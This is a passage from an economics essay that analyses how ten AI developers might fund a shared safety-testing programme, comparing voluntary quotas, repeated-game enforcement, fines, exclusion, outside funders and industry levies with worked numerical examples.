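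A larger group would not restore it. If each developer's benefit stayed the same, one decisive payment would affect more developers, so b would grow in proportion to the size of the group, and Δ would shrink too slowly to compensate. Sugaya and Wolitzky require b to stay within a fixed limit as the group grows. They show that in a sufficiently large group, if every other player takes either the selfish action or one particular alternative, a player must then do better with the selfish action than with that alternative, whatever the mixture. A threshold game violates this condition because a developer does better to pay when exactly one payment is missing.

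The limit on contributions still holds, because it depends on each developer's own gain from copying and not on how a payment affects the others. In the example, contributions of at most 48 a year could buy average benefits of up to about 160. Sceptics can therefore use the theorem to argue that willing developers will pay little relative to what the programme is worth to them. To conclude that the group will gain little, they would also need to show that the payments fall short of the programme's cost.

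The sharpness of the threshold matters for the same reason. A test suite has a less sharp threshold, so each payment may add only a modest amount to everybody's safety, and no single developer's payment would determine whether the whole benefit is provided. If the total benefit from one payment also stays about the same as more developers join, the welfare result applies in full.

### Why rewards for payers do not help

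The 2020 theorem covers only "anonymous" games, in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who they are. It therefore does not cover an obvious remedy, in which developers that can see who paid give money, shared staff or better commercial terms only to the payers.

Sugaya and Wolitzky examine this possibility in their 2023 paper. In one of their games, each player chooses every period whether to work, which lowers the player's own payoff and raises everyone else's. Each player can also send money to any other player, but one cent of every dollar sent is lost. Free riders neither work nor send money, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call "Shirk and Stiff".

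Shirk and Stiff is not pairwise dominant, because a generous player who receives enough money from others can end up with more than a free rider. In the testing programme, for example, suppose eight developers pay 7.5 each, and seven of them then send 2 each to the eighth. Ignoring the lost cents, the eighth ends the year with 26.5, while a free rider gets 20.

But the other seven willing developers funded the reward, and they now have 10.5 each. The average among the eight is still 12.5. Moving money among the payers cannot raise their average, and the free riders, who sent nothing, still have more than that.

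This is the idea behind a "population dominant" action, which earns any player who takes it more than the population average, by at least c times the fraction of players doing something else. The rest of the proof hardly changes. Free riders do better than willing players on average, so a willing player would gain by copying them unless doing so noticeably changed the count. In a large group with a smooth distribution of free riders, willing players must therefore almost always shirk and stiff as well.

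A reward can still give an individual developer a reason not to copy a free rider, since copying means giving up the 14 that it would receive as the lucky eighth. But a copier also avoids the cost of sending rewards. Averaged over the developers, the reward that a copier gives up is no larger than the payments it saves.

Cooperation depends on whether the group can push a free rider's payoff below the average without hurting itself as much. This is possible in a prisoner's dilemma where players recognise their partners, because willing players can cooperate with each other and defect against known free riders. The free riders then do worse than the rest, so copying them is unattractive. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse to their theorem along these lines. If players observe every action and are patient enough, and some pattern of play makes willing players sufficiently better off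 than free riders, there is an equilibrium in which the willing players reveal themselves in the first period and cooperate from then on.

Another of their examples lies between the two cases and would resemble testing by pairs of developers. Suppose developers meet in random pairs and each can test the other's model. A test costs the tester 2 and is worth 6 to the partner, and the published findings are worth X to every other developer. The group can refuse to test a free rider's models but cannot stop the free rider from reading the findings. In a group of N, each test raises a bystander's payoff by X and the average payoff by (6 − 2 + (N − 2)X)/N. The bystander gains more than the average when X is greater than 2, half the pair's net gain.

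If X is below 2, refusing to test a free rider's models leaves it worse off than the others, and patient developers can keep testing each other. If X is above 2, free riding is population dominant. Cooperation then collapses if payoffs also stay within fixed limits as the group grows, as the theorem requires. Refusing to test a free rider's models becomes a weaker punishment as the findings become more widely useful.

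The testing programme as described has no such private benefit to withhold, because everybody gets the 20. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that voluntary provision fails in large groups when the only incentives are withdrawing the good and rewarding contributors, although involuntary fines on non-payers or a funder known to be reliable would change the result.

### Related results on private values and noisy records

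Economists had reached a similar conclusion about public goods three decades earlier, without repeated play. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision that every member of a group must agree to. Each member privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. Under the Coase theorem, as they state it, bargaining always reaches the efficient outcome. They prove that if the members' values are independent, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero under very mild conditions as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient decision.

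The reason is closely related to the copying argument. A member that values the project highly can pretend to value it little in order to pay less. In a large group, one such claim rarely changes the decision, so the member risks almost nothing by making it. Sugaya and Wolitzky use their detectability measure to give a short proof of a version of the theorem. When payoffs are suitably scaled, no type of player pays more than Δ on average, so the average payment per member shrinks to zero as the group grows. If the cost per member stays fixed, the group can almost never afford the project.

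Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that members' values are independent, but it allows members to differ systematically. Sugaya and Wolitzky's allows correlation, so that developers might all become less willing to pay in a bad year for the industry, but it assumes that members are interchangeable. Both results on public goods assume that total cost rises in proportion to group size. That may be true of evaluators' time, if each new developer brings models to test, but not of a test suite that costs the same however many developers use it.

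Newer work finds the same difficulty under other assumptions. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) models a profit-maximising firm that sells a public good to buyers who place either a high or a low value on it. The firm has no reliable estimate of how many buyers of each type there are, and it guards against the worst cases first. No buyer can be made worse off by taking part.

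Suppose this model has ten developers and the programme costs 60. The programme is worth 20 to a developer with a high value and nothing to one with a low value, so three high values would cover the cost. The firm's chosen scheme provides the programme for certain if all ten developers value it highly, but the probability falls to about 70 percent if nine do and 46 percent if eight do. The firm provides it less often when fewer developers report a high value, to give those with high values a reason to admit it. Kambhampati shows that if the cost per person is fixed and the group becomes very large, the good is likely to be provided only when nearly everybody values it highly.

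Another line of research attributes the failure to poor records instead of hidden types. Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990) studied large repeated games in which each player's action has little effect on a noisy signal that everybody sees. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* extends their results using differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to protect individuals in a database. A signal meets the standard if changing one player's action alters the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant. With ε = 0.1 and no constant, skipping a payment could make any signal at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The threat of a reaction is then too weak to keep anybody paying, and for a given discount factor the players end up close to an equilibrium of the one-period game.

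Patience can solve this problem, because for any given amount of noise, sufficiently patient developers would keep paying. Suppose skipping one payment saves a developer 6 but raises the chance of the programme ending for good by five percentage points. If the programme is worth 14 a year to the developer, the expected loss is 0.05 × 14δ/(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor. This loss outweighs the saving once δ reaches about 0.9. If the signal is ten times weaker, so that the chance rises by only half a percentage point, δ must reach about 0.99.

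Better records can also fix the problem, and the results of Green and Sabourian no longer apply once the list of payments is public. But neither better records nor a promise to stay in the scheme for a long time works against hidden types, so developers that want to answer the sceptics have to do more.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends first on uncertainty about how many free riders there are. If all ten developers know that exactly two are free riders, a copier immediately becomes a third non-payer and everybody knows that somebody is pretending. Δ is then 1, and the cap on a willing developer's average payment rises from 6.04 to 20. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a more artificial example in which the players know only that the number of free riders is even. One copier would make the number of non-payers odd, so Δ is again 1.

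AI developers are unlikely to know the exact number, but they may have a good idea of it. If each developer is more likely to be willing, the possible counts bunch together and the cap rises:

| Probability that a developer is willing | Detectability Δ | Cap on a willing developer's average payment | Cap on the group's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 6.0 | 48 |
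| 0.9 | 0.387 | 7.7 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 0.630 | 12.6 | 120 |

At 0.9, the cap on the total is already above the programme's cost of 60, so the cap alone no longer proves that money is short. A yearly programme is still impossible, because developers would pay nothing if it ran regardless of what they did. The sceptics' case is much stronger for a group in which half the developers may be free riders than for one in which nearly all have shown some willingness to pay.

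Symmetry is harder to defend for AI developers. The theorems treat the players as interchangeable, but a few large companies would probably gain more from joint testing than the rest, and carry more of its cost. If everybody knows that a particular company's payment is essential, that company is decisive far more often than 30 percent of the time and has less to gain by copying a free rider. According to the 2023 paper, another weakness is that if certain players' types are especially closely linked, the group can detect a copier by looking at the players it usually resembles. For instance, if two developers have the same owner, one might nearly always be willing to pay when the other is, so if only one paid, the rest of the group would suspect the other of pretending to be unwilling.

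The model also assumes that the group learns about a developer only from what that developer and the others do in the game. Real companies may reveal what they would be willing to pay in other ways, such as through a disclosed budget, a signed contract or a leaked internal memo. Evidence that a free rider would not produce makes it riskier for a willing company to imitate one, although companies that hope to do so have a reason to suppress that evidence.

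Unlike the willing developers in the example, some developers might pay out of conviction, even if copying a free rider would be cheaper. The cap does not apply to them. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for players committed to other kinds of behaviour and find that their conclusion still holds for the remaining, self-interested players. A few committed payers could still matter a great deal when the programme is only 12 short of its cost.

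The theorems also concern large groups, and ten developers are a small one. For ten players in the random-pairs prisoner's dilemma, the general upper bound on how often willing players cooperate is 104 percent, which rules out nothing. The direct calculation for the testing programme does rule out some outcomes, but it still allows a scheme that fails only in some years. Showing that ten developers cannot fund joint testing at all would require a different argument, such as that they would struggle to agree on who pays or might each expect that nobody will.

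## The view that a quota shared among the willing can pay for the programme

Supporters of a quota concede that a voluntary programme will sometimes fail even when it is worth running. They argue that it can still run most of the time, as long as willing developers would rather join than pose as free riders.

### The quota rule

The ten developers first agree on a quota. Each then decides whether to join, without knowing what the others will do. If enough join to meet the quota, the programme runs and the joiners split the cost of 60 equally. If too few join, it does not run and nobody pays.

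Because the share adjusts to the number of joiners, the group never collects too much. A fixed payment with a refund and a full rebate is equivalent.

Many international treaties use a similar rule and come into force only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* examines why countries that expect to be tempted to free ride would restrict themselves in this way. It models a three-stage game that determines both the minimum and the number of signatories. In equilibrium, some of the countries form a coalition sustained by a binding minimum.

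### When joining pays

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) gives a general formula in which a player who contributes to a threshold good gains the good's value minus the cost if the contribution is decisive, and loses the cost otherwise. Under the quota rule, nobody pays for a failed programme, so contributors lose nothing when too few join. When more than enough join, each extra contributor lowers the share, so the loss is smaller.

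Let k be the quota and N the number of other developers that join. If N is exactly k − 1, a willing developer is decisive, and joining earns it 20 − 60/k instead of nothing. If N is k or more, the programme runs anyway, and joining only costs the developer its share of 60/(N + 1). Joining is therefore worthwhile if

P(N = k − 1) × (20 − 60/k) ≥ Σ P(N = j) × 60/(j + 1), summed over j from k to 9.

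The left-hand side is the chance of being decisive times the net gain. The right-hand side is the share the developer can expect to pay when the others would have been enough.

### The best quota for ten developers

If every willing developer joins, exactly seven of the other nine join with probability 0.302, eight with probability 0.302 and all nine with probability 0.134, as in the sceptics' calculation.

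With a quota of 8, the left-hand side is 0.302 × 12.5, or 3.77, and the right-hand side is 0.302 × 6.67 + 0.134 × 6, or 2.82. Joining is worth about 0.96 a year more than hiding, so every willing developer joins. The programme then runs whenever at least eight of the ten are willing, which happens about 68 percent of the time.

Although at least seven developers are willing about 88 percent of the time, a willing developer would rather hide its willingness under a quota of 7. Its probability of being decisive would be only 0.176, which makes the left-hand side 2.01, while the right-hand side rises to 5.08.

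| Quota | Expected gain from being decisive | Expected share when the others suffice | Does joining pay? | Chance that enough developers are willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.66 | 6.59 | No | 97% |
| 7 | 2.01 | 5.08 | No | 88% |
| 8 | 3.77 | 2.82 | Yes | 68% |
| 9 | 4.03 | 0.81 | Yes | 38% |
| 10 | 1.88 | 0 | Yes | 11% |

Under a quota of 8, a willing developer pays 5.08 a year on average, which respects the sceptics' cap of 6.04.

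With a quota of 7, the programme would still have some members. As some willing developers hide, each of the others becomes more likely to decide whether the programme runs, until joining and hiding are equally good. If all willing developers behave alike, each joins with a probability of about 0.86, and the programme runs about 62 percent of the time. This is less than the 68 percent the group could have had if it had not aimed for 88 percent.

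The choice of quota depends on how willing the developers believe each other to be. The next table gives the chance that the programme runs under three different beliefs. Where joining is not worthwhile for every willing developer, the figures allow for some of them hiding their willingness.

| Probability that a developer is willing | Quota of 7 | Quota of 8 | Quota of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 62% | 38% | 15% |
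| 0.8 | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 78% | 74% |

A quota of 7 gives the same result in every row because any increase in willingness is offset by more hiding. A quota of 8 is the best of the three if developers are willing with probability 0.8 or 0.9, but a poor choice at 0.7, because there are often fewer than eight willing developers. Setting the quota too high can therefore do more damage than setting it too low.

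In the worked example, the developers should have little trouble agreeing on a quota of 8. A willing developer expects to gain 9.7 a year under that quota, compared with 8.7 under a quota of 7 and 5.9 under 9. Even a free rider does slightly better with 8 than with 7, and far better than with 9.

As in other threshold games, nobody joining is still an equilibrium, but it is fragile if joining itself costs nothing. With a quota of 8, a willing developer gains by joining if each of the others has a chance of joining that is above zero and at most five in six.

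### Volunteer-based organisations

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, analyse a mechanism similar to the quota. In their game, every member of a group benefits if at least m of them act, and each member privately knows its own cost of acting. The group can set up what they call a volunteer-based organisation, which asks each member whether it is willing to act. If fewer than m volunteer, the organisation calls on nobody. If more than m volunteer, it picks exactly m of them at random.

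A simpler scheme would draw names from the whole group. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three of ten people to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each person, and giving up the afternoon costs each of them between 0 and 1. Everybody would accept a random draw in advance, because even a person with a cost of 1 has only a 0.3 chance of having to help. But anyone drawn who had a cost above 0.5 would stay at home. Volunteers who are called on do turn up, because each has a cost below the benefit and knows that the organisation has called on exactly two others, so the event needs all three.

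Members volunteer if their cost is below a certain cut-off. For a member exactly at the cut-off,

cost × chance of having to act = benefit × chance of being decisive.

This is Bolle's condition for threshold games with one change. His players pay whatever happens, while volunteers act only if the organisation needs them.

Drawing lots among volunteers costs each of them the same, on average, as splitting the bill equally. If nine developers volunteer and a lottery excuses one of them from paying 7.5, each pays about 6.7 on average. Battaglini and Palfrey's condition can therefore be used to check the quota of 8. A joiner would pay 7.5 with probability 0.678, or 5.08 on average, and its chance of being decisive is worth 20 × 0.302, or 6.04, so it would join. Without the refund and the lottery, it would pay 7.5 every time, which is more than 6.04, and it would refuse. With both in place, the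 programme's cost could rise from 60 to about 71 before willing developers stopped joining, which is a fairly comfortable margin.

In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, the free riders are the members whose costs exceed the cut-off, so a better scheme turns some of them into volunteers. The testing example makes the harsher assumption that free riders never pay on any terms, although it also assumes that all the willing developers are equally keen.

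Battaglini and Palfrey find that a large group's chance of success depends on how quickly the required number of volunteers grows with the group's size. Success becomes almost certain if that number grows more slowly than the group's size raised to the power of two thirds. If it grows faster, the chance of success falls towards zero with or without an organisation, but much more slowly with one. In one of their examples, unorganised groups of 200 or more have no chance of success, while organised groups of more than 10,000 still succeed over 20 percent of the time. They also prove that, in large groups, a volunteer-based organisation is close to the best that members can do if they can neither compel nor pay each other.

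Their game is played once. Joint testing goes on for years, which raises the question of whether the developers that join will keep paying.

### Keeping joiners to their promise

Suppose eight developers have joined and each owes 7.5 a year. The operator runs the year's tests on credit and learns only afterwards that one of the eight did not pay. The joiners have agreed to end the programme permanently if this happens, which is the farmers' rule applied to joiners only. Skipping a payment brings 20 once, while paying brings 12.5 every year, so paying is at least as good whenever the discount factor δ is 0.375 or more. This threshold is the share divided by the benefit, so it falls to 0.3 with ten joiners.

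If a member stops paying, the whole programme has to stop, because an expelled member would still benefit for free. The threat to stop the programme can work because a member, unlike an outsider, has already shown that it will pay when it has reason to.

If developers pay after testing, a free rider could join with no intention of paying. For example, it could join seven willing developers as the eighth member and get a year of testing at their expense. The operator can prevent this by collecting every share before the tests begin.

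Suspending the programme for good is also harsher than necessary. Under a one-year suspension, each joiner loses 12.5 the following year, which outweighs the 7.5 saved, provided δ is at least 0.6.

Short suspensions are especially useful when the joiners see only a rough total. Suppose late transfers and unexpected costs make the account look short in one year out of twenty even when everyone has paid, and a missed payment makes it look short nine times out of ten. At a discount factor of 0.9, joiners that stop for good after the first short year can expect an average of only 8.6 a year instead of 12.5, because the account will eventually look short even if everyone pays. If they stop for one year and then resume, they average about 12. The threat of a one-year suspension is still enough to deter non-payment, because skipping a payment saves 7.5 but the higher risk of a suspension costs about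 9.2. Suspensions have to be longer when the account is a less reliable sign of missed payments. If a missed payment made it look short only three times in ten, the joiners would have to stop for four years each time and would average 10.8.

Economists have long studied this problem in markets. van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, cite Green and Porter's 1984 model, in which firms see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. In their own model, a designer chooses how closely to watch the players and how much to announce, weighing accuracy against expense and privacy. They show that two announcements, "good" and "bad", can be enough to sustain efficient sharing among players who are not especially patient. An accountant for the testing programme could likewise announce only whether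 the year's money was complete, and keep each company's finances confidential. However, their results apply to resources that users make worse for one another, and they explicitly exclude pure public goods. The results therefore fit evaluators' time better than published findings.

### Taking turns and enforcing a minimum

Those who join can take turns paying instead of splitting the bill every year. *It's Your Turn* (Riyanto and Roy, 2017) describes how three players can rotate in a repeated threshold game. If the good needs one contributor, A pays in the first round, B in the second and C in the third. If it needs two, A and B pay first, then B and C, then A and C. The group never contributes more than the good requires, and over time everyone contributes equally. However, Riyanto and Roy point out that fairness conflicts with efficiency if players' costs differ, because the lowest-cost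 arrangement has the same low-cost players contribute every time.

Rotation would suit things that are hard to divide, such as hosting a secure test facility, but it requires more patience than an equal split. Suppose four of the eight joiners pay 15 in odd years and the other four pay 15 in even years. A developer gains only 5 in a year when it pays, then 20 the next year, when it doesn't. If the others again notice a missed payment only after the tests, δ must be at least 0.5 for the developer to be willing to pay. If one developer covered the entire 60 every eighth year, it would lose 40 in that year, and δ would have to be about 0.68 even though its refusal would stop the programme at once.

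Enforcing part of each contribution by contract could reduce the patience needed to sustain cooperation, but it could also increase it. Each of the eight joiners might sign a legally enforceable contract for 3 of its 7.5 and pay the rest voluntarily. İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, studies such a mixture and compares it to NATO, whose members must pay relatively small amounts for daily operations and decide for themselves whether to meet a much larger spending target. The enforced minimum makes defection less tempting because it limits how much a defector can save. But it also guarantees some of the good after cooperation breaks down, so players have less reason to fear a breakdown. In the cases that İriş works through in detail, the second effect is larger, so players must be more patient to keep cooperating when the minimum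 is raised.

The result need not hold for a good with a sharp threshold. If the eight joiners were paying for a secure facility, contracts for 3 each would raise 24 after a breakdown, which would be too little to build it, and the joiners would get their money back. A defector would still save only 4.5 instead of 7.5, so the discount factor needed for cooperation would fall from 0.375 to about 0.26.

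A test suite behaves more as İriş expects. Suppose the first 30 units spent on it are worth half a unit each to every developer, and the next 30 a sixth of a unit each, so that the full suite is still worth 20. Joiners would keep paying without contracts if δ were at least 0.33, but with contracts δ would have to be at least 0.52, because the guaranteed 24 units would buy the most valuable tests regardless. Developers sharing a test suite might therefore do better to enforce either the full payment or none of it.

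### Why repetition does not bring out hidden developers

All these arrangements work only on developers that have joined, and a willing developer can still pass as a free rider by staying out.

Repetition can even make hiding more attractive. If developers' types never change, the 68 percent is the chance that a particular group of ten gets its programme at all, not the share of years in which it runs. Willing developers join because they might lose the programme for good if the quota is missed. But if the group will try again next year, a willing developer can hide for a year and see how many others join. If eight or more do, it rides free from then on. If exactly seven do, it joins the following year, having lost only one year of testing.

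With a quota of 8, waiting in this way beats joining at once unless the discount factor δ is below about 0.25. Patience therefore helps keep joiners paying but also encourages willing developers to wait. At a δ of 0.9, they would join at once only if a missed quota kept the programme closed for at least 14 years.

A more flexible scheme lets each developer state its own condition. In a conditional contribution mechanism, players make offers such as "I will pay if at least eight of us do", and the organiser carries out the largest set of offers whose conditions are all met. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) develops the idea for groups that face the same decision repeatedly. Conditional offers protect developers from paying when too few others do, and developers can revise offers that fail. If seven willing developers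 all asked for eight payers in the first year, they could ask for seven in the next.

But a developer can use its condition to avoid paying. Suppose eight of the ten developers say they are willing to pay. Seven offer to pay if at least seven do, and the eighth offers to pay only if all ten do, which it never expects to happen. The programme runs without the eighth developer, and the others cannot tell whether it is being cautious or free riding.

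### When seven developers want to go ahead anyway

Exactly seven of the ten developers are willing about 20 percent of the time. Under a quota of 8, they have to let the programme lapse, although each would gain about 11.4 a year by splitting the cost seven ways. Even four developers could gain by splitting the cost, and fewer than four are willing less than 0.1 percent of the time. So nearly every time the quota fails, the developers that joined could have afforded the programme.

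The seven joiners will want to lower the quota, and nobody has a reason to stop them. The three outsiders would each get 20 a year without paying, so a clause requiring all ten developers to approve any change would not prevent this. But if willing developers foresee that seven joiners will go ahead anyway, the quota is effectively 7, and they would rather hide their willingness to pay.

The quota can still work if the group sometimes goes ahead with only seven members. Let y be the probability that it does so when seven have joined. Joining as the seventh member then has some value, which adds 2.01y to the expected gain from joining. But staying out when seven others have joined becomes less risky, which subtracts 6.04y. The advantage of joining falls from 0.96 to 0.96 − 4.03y, and it disappears when y reaches about 0.24. If the group went ahead slightly less than one time in four when seven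 joined, it would still attract every willing developer, and its programme would run nearly 73 percent of the time. The group would have to decide these cases by lottery and resist the temptation to overrule a draw that went against the programme.

If joiners go ahead whenever they can gain by it, the real quota is four, and a single willing developer is unlikely to decide whether the programme runs. If all willing developers also behave alike, each joins with a probability of about 0.23, and the programme runs about 10 percent of the time.

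In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) make this objection in general terms. They argue that if agreements are truly voluntary, people must first decide whether to bargain, and only those who take part can strike a deal. This challenges the Coase theorem's claim that bargaining is always efficient. In their public-goods model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In Hong and Lim's (2016) experiment with this game, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted.

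Renegotiation looks more promising if it includes the outsiders. In *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities*, Hirai and Shinohara (2024) study a model in which the participants first produce some of the good and then renegotiate its level with those who stayed out. They find that many players may take part. This is harder to apply to the testing programme, because the joiners can produce nothing until they reach the threshold. Seven joiners could still invite an eighth, and a willing outsider would accept, since it would gain 12.5 by paying. But a developer that expected such an invitation within weeks would lose almost nothing by hiding until it came.

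To make the quota credible, the joiners need an outsider to enforce it. They could agree in advance that each will forfeit more than 11.4 a year to a third party if it helps to fund the programme with fewer than eight members. The third party would need the right to enforce payment, or the developers could cancel the agreement as soon as it became inconvenient. The developers would also have to accept, before knowing how many of them were willing, that the agreement might stop a safety programme that all ten wanted. Some may refuse for that reason alone, especially if a dangerous model is close to release.

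Suspension after a missed payment raises a similar problem, because all eight joiners would gain by forgiving the offender and continuing the programme. A milder remedy is to continue if the offender pays 16 the following year, which covers its usual 7.5, the missed 7.5 and a penalty of 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 8.5 costs the offender slightly more than it saved, but paying is still better for it than losing the programme. The others can then punish it without harming themselves. Seven developers that fall one short of the quota cannot demand this payment from anyone, because they do not know whether an eighth willing developer exists.

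## The view that payment must be compelled or the benefits withheld

Under a quota, a free rider gets the same testing as the payers and keeps its money. Supporters of this view want to end that advantage. If non-payers ended the year worse off than payers, a willing developer would have no reason to pose as a free rider, however many real ones there were. A government could bring this about by fining non-payers, or the programme's operator could by refusing them something they want.

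### Why fines work where rewards fail

Suppose eight developers pay 7.5 each and two pay nothing. The payers end the year with 12.5 each and the others with 20. As the sceptics showed, the payers cannot close this gap by rewarding each other, because their average stays at 12.5. Now suppose a government takes 10 from each non-payer and puts it towards the programme. The eight payers then have 40 left to cover, or 5 each. They end up with 15 each, and the non-payers with 10.

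The fine hurts only the non-payers, whereas suspending the programme would leave all ten developers with 0. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that the fine must also be involuntary. Free riders never pay by choice, so someone with the legal power to take the money must collect it.

A fine also removes the need to let the programme fail. Under a voluntary scheme, a willing developer pays only because its refusal might stop the programme, which limits its average payment to about 6.04. If a non-payer faces a fine F with probability p, the limit becomes

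average payment ≤ 20 × chance of being decisive + pF.

The programme can then run every year if pF is at least as large as the share, even though no single developer is decisive.

### How large the fine must be

Suppose the government charges each of the ten developers 6 and audits each with a probability of one in four. A developer that doesn't pay saves 6 but has a one in four chance of being fined, so the fine must be at least 6/0.25, or 24. The government can set this fine without knowing which developers are willing to pay.

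With a fine of exactly 24, a developer that never pays loses an average of 6 a year, as much as one that always pays. If two developers never pay, the other eight contribute 48 and fines bring in an average of 12, which together cover the 60 the fund needs. However, in 56 percent of years the audits catch neither of the two, leaving the fund 12 short, so it needs a reserve.

Audits matter only if non-payment is hard to see. With a fixed levy, the collector knows who has not paid, and a fine slightly above 6 is enough to deter non-payment. Developers can conceal what they owe when the amount depends on something they report, such as the computing power they used for training. A developer that hid half of it might save 3, and deterring that at the same audit rate would take a fine of 12.

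Fines must be larger if auditors make mistakes. If they also wrongly fine an honest developer one time in twenty, cheating raises the risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points. The fine must then be at least 30, and honest developers lose an average of 1.5 a year to mistaken fines. The government must also be able to collect the fine. A developer with only 10 left can pay no more than that of a fine of 24, so the auditors would have to check it six years in ten to deter it.

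A smaller fine can support a quota. With a quota of 7, a willing developer did better by hiding than by joining, but only by about 3.1 a year. A one-in-four chance of a fine slightly above 12 for staying out would make joining the better choice. Every willing developer would then join, and the programme would run 88 percent of the time, compared with the 68 percent possible under a quota of 8.

### Refusing access

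The programme's operator cannot fine anyone, but it may be able to refuse a non-payer time in the secure facility, detailed reports on its own models, or a certificate that reassures customers. Suppose these benefits make up 8 of the programme's 20 units of value, and the other 12 come from a safer industry, which benefits everyone. A developer shut out of the programme then gets 12. With eight payers, each gets 12.5 after paying its share, so paying is just worthwhile. With ten payers, each gets 14. With seven, each gets only 11.4 and would rather be shut out, unless its departure would stop the programme. Exclusion therefore works better when membership is already high.

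A certificate for members can also be combined with a quota. If it were worth 3.4 a year on top of the 20, every willing developer would join under a quota of 7.

Withholding safety findings, however, would harm members as well as non-payers. Suppose the tests reveal a way to make models give instructions for building a weapon, and a non-payer's model has the same fault. Keeping the finding from that developer would leave the danger in place for everyone. If each uncorrected rival cost every other developer 1 a year, shutting out two would cost the eight members 16 a year in total. Even after a rival refused to pay, the members would rather tell it about the fault, so it would have little reason to believe a threat to withhold the finding. The operator would do better to publish urgent findings and withhold only the facility, the detailed reports and the certificate.

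A certificate is most powerful when companies cannot sell without it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, give the example of American drug regulation. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The agency treats an application as incomplete until the company pays, and the company cannot sell the drug without approval.

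Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give an economic reason for controlling the release of AI models instead of only charging for the harm they do. In their model, a developer is more optimistic than society about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. If society sees a 5 percent chance of damage worth 1,000 and the developer sees a 1 percent chance, the developer expects a tax equal to the damage to cost it 10 instead of 50. A tax set in advance can correct the decision to release, but it may lead the developer to experiment too much before then.

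The best policy in their model has two stages. The regulator first approves the AI system or orders a trial on a set number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release. The model has only one developer, so it does not settle how several should share the cost of testing. But it shows how approval could enforce payment, since a regulator that controls release can require developers to contribute first.

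### A funder that everyone can rely on

Compulsion may be unnecessary if a dependable outsider pays. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider two groups, agents who can work for everyone's benefit and principals who can send them money. If each principal might be a type that never pays, the principals in a large group almost always keep their money, and the agents stop working. But if everybody knows that the principals are rational, or if there is a single principal, who cannot hide among other funders and has enough money, there is an equilibrium in which the rational agents always work and the principals pay each agent who does.

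In the testing example, such a funder would have to pay only part of the cost. If it reliably covered 28 of the 60 whenever the programme ran, the developers would have to raise only 32, and every willing developer would join under a quota of 7. The programme would run 88 percent of the time, so the funder would pay about 25 a year on average.

A compulsory levy could have the same effect. If the government took 3 a year from each developer, it would raise 30, and a quota of 7 could raise the rest. Partial compulsion can therefore rescue a voluntary scheme, as long as developers cannot recover the levy by leaving the quota unmet.

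It is easier to assume that a funder is dependable than to make it so. Kalkar and colleagues describe the trust through which Meta finances its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back money it has put into the trust, which began with $130 million over six years. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so its funding is secure only until the money already there runs out.

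### Levies in other industries

In three existing arrangements, an industry pays for its own oversight, and a proposal for AI companies would extend the principle to the cost of accidents.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How the amount is set | What happens to a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator | Listed companies and broker-dealers | The regulator's budget, divided among listed companies by market value | Legal action, and auditors may not approve its accounts |
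| US nuclear operators' institute | Companies that run nuclear plants | Membership dues, based on the number of sites and reactors | It risks losing cover from the industry's mutual insurer |
| EU supervision of large platforms | The largest online platforms and search engines | Supervision costs, divided by number of EU users, up to a cap | The European Commission can enforce payment under national court procedures |
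| Shared residual liability (proposed) | Other frontier AI firms, after a catastrophe | Damages the responsible firm cannot pay, divided by riskiness | No specific penalty proposed |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Kalkar and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI because the law requires companies to pay for it and a separate body, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its budget. The board's rules also bar auditors from giving a clean opinion to a company with an overdue fee, which is a form of exclusion. A listed company needs that opinion to satisfy investors and regulators, so refusing to pay would harm it far more than paying the fee.

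Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and AI developers might have a similar fear. The institute inspects and rates plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Membership is formally voluntary, but insurance gives each operator a private reason to belong, beyond its interest in the industry's reputation.

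The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets the Commission recover its supervision costs from the platforms it supervises. The fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges left the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error, and they did not question the principle of charging. The cap may matter more for AI than the ruling does, because a company with no net income owes nothing under such a rule. A levy on AI developers that run at a loss would need another basis, such as revenue or computing power.

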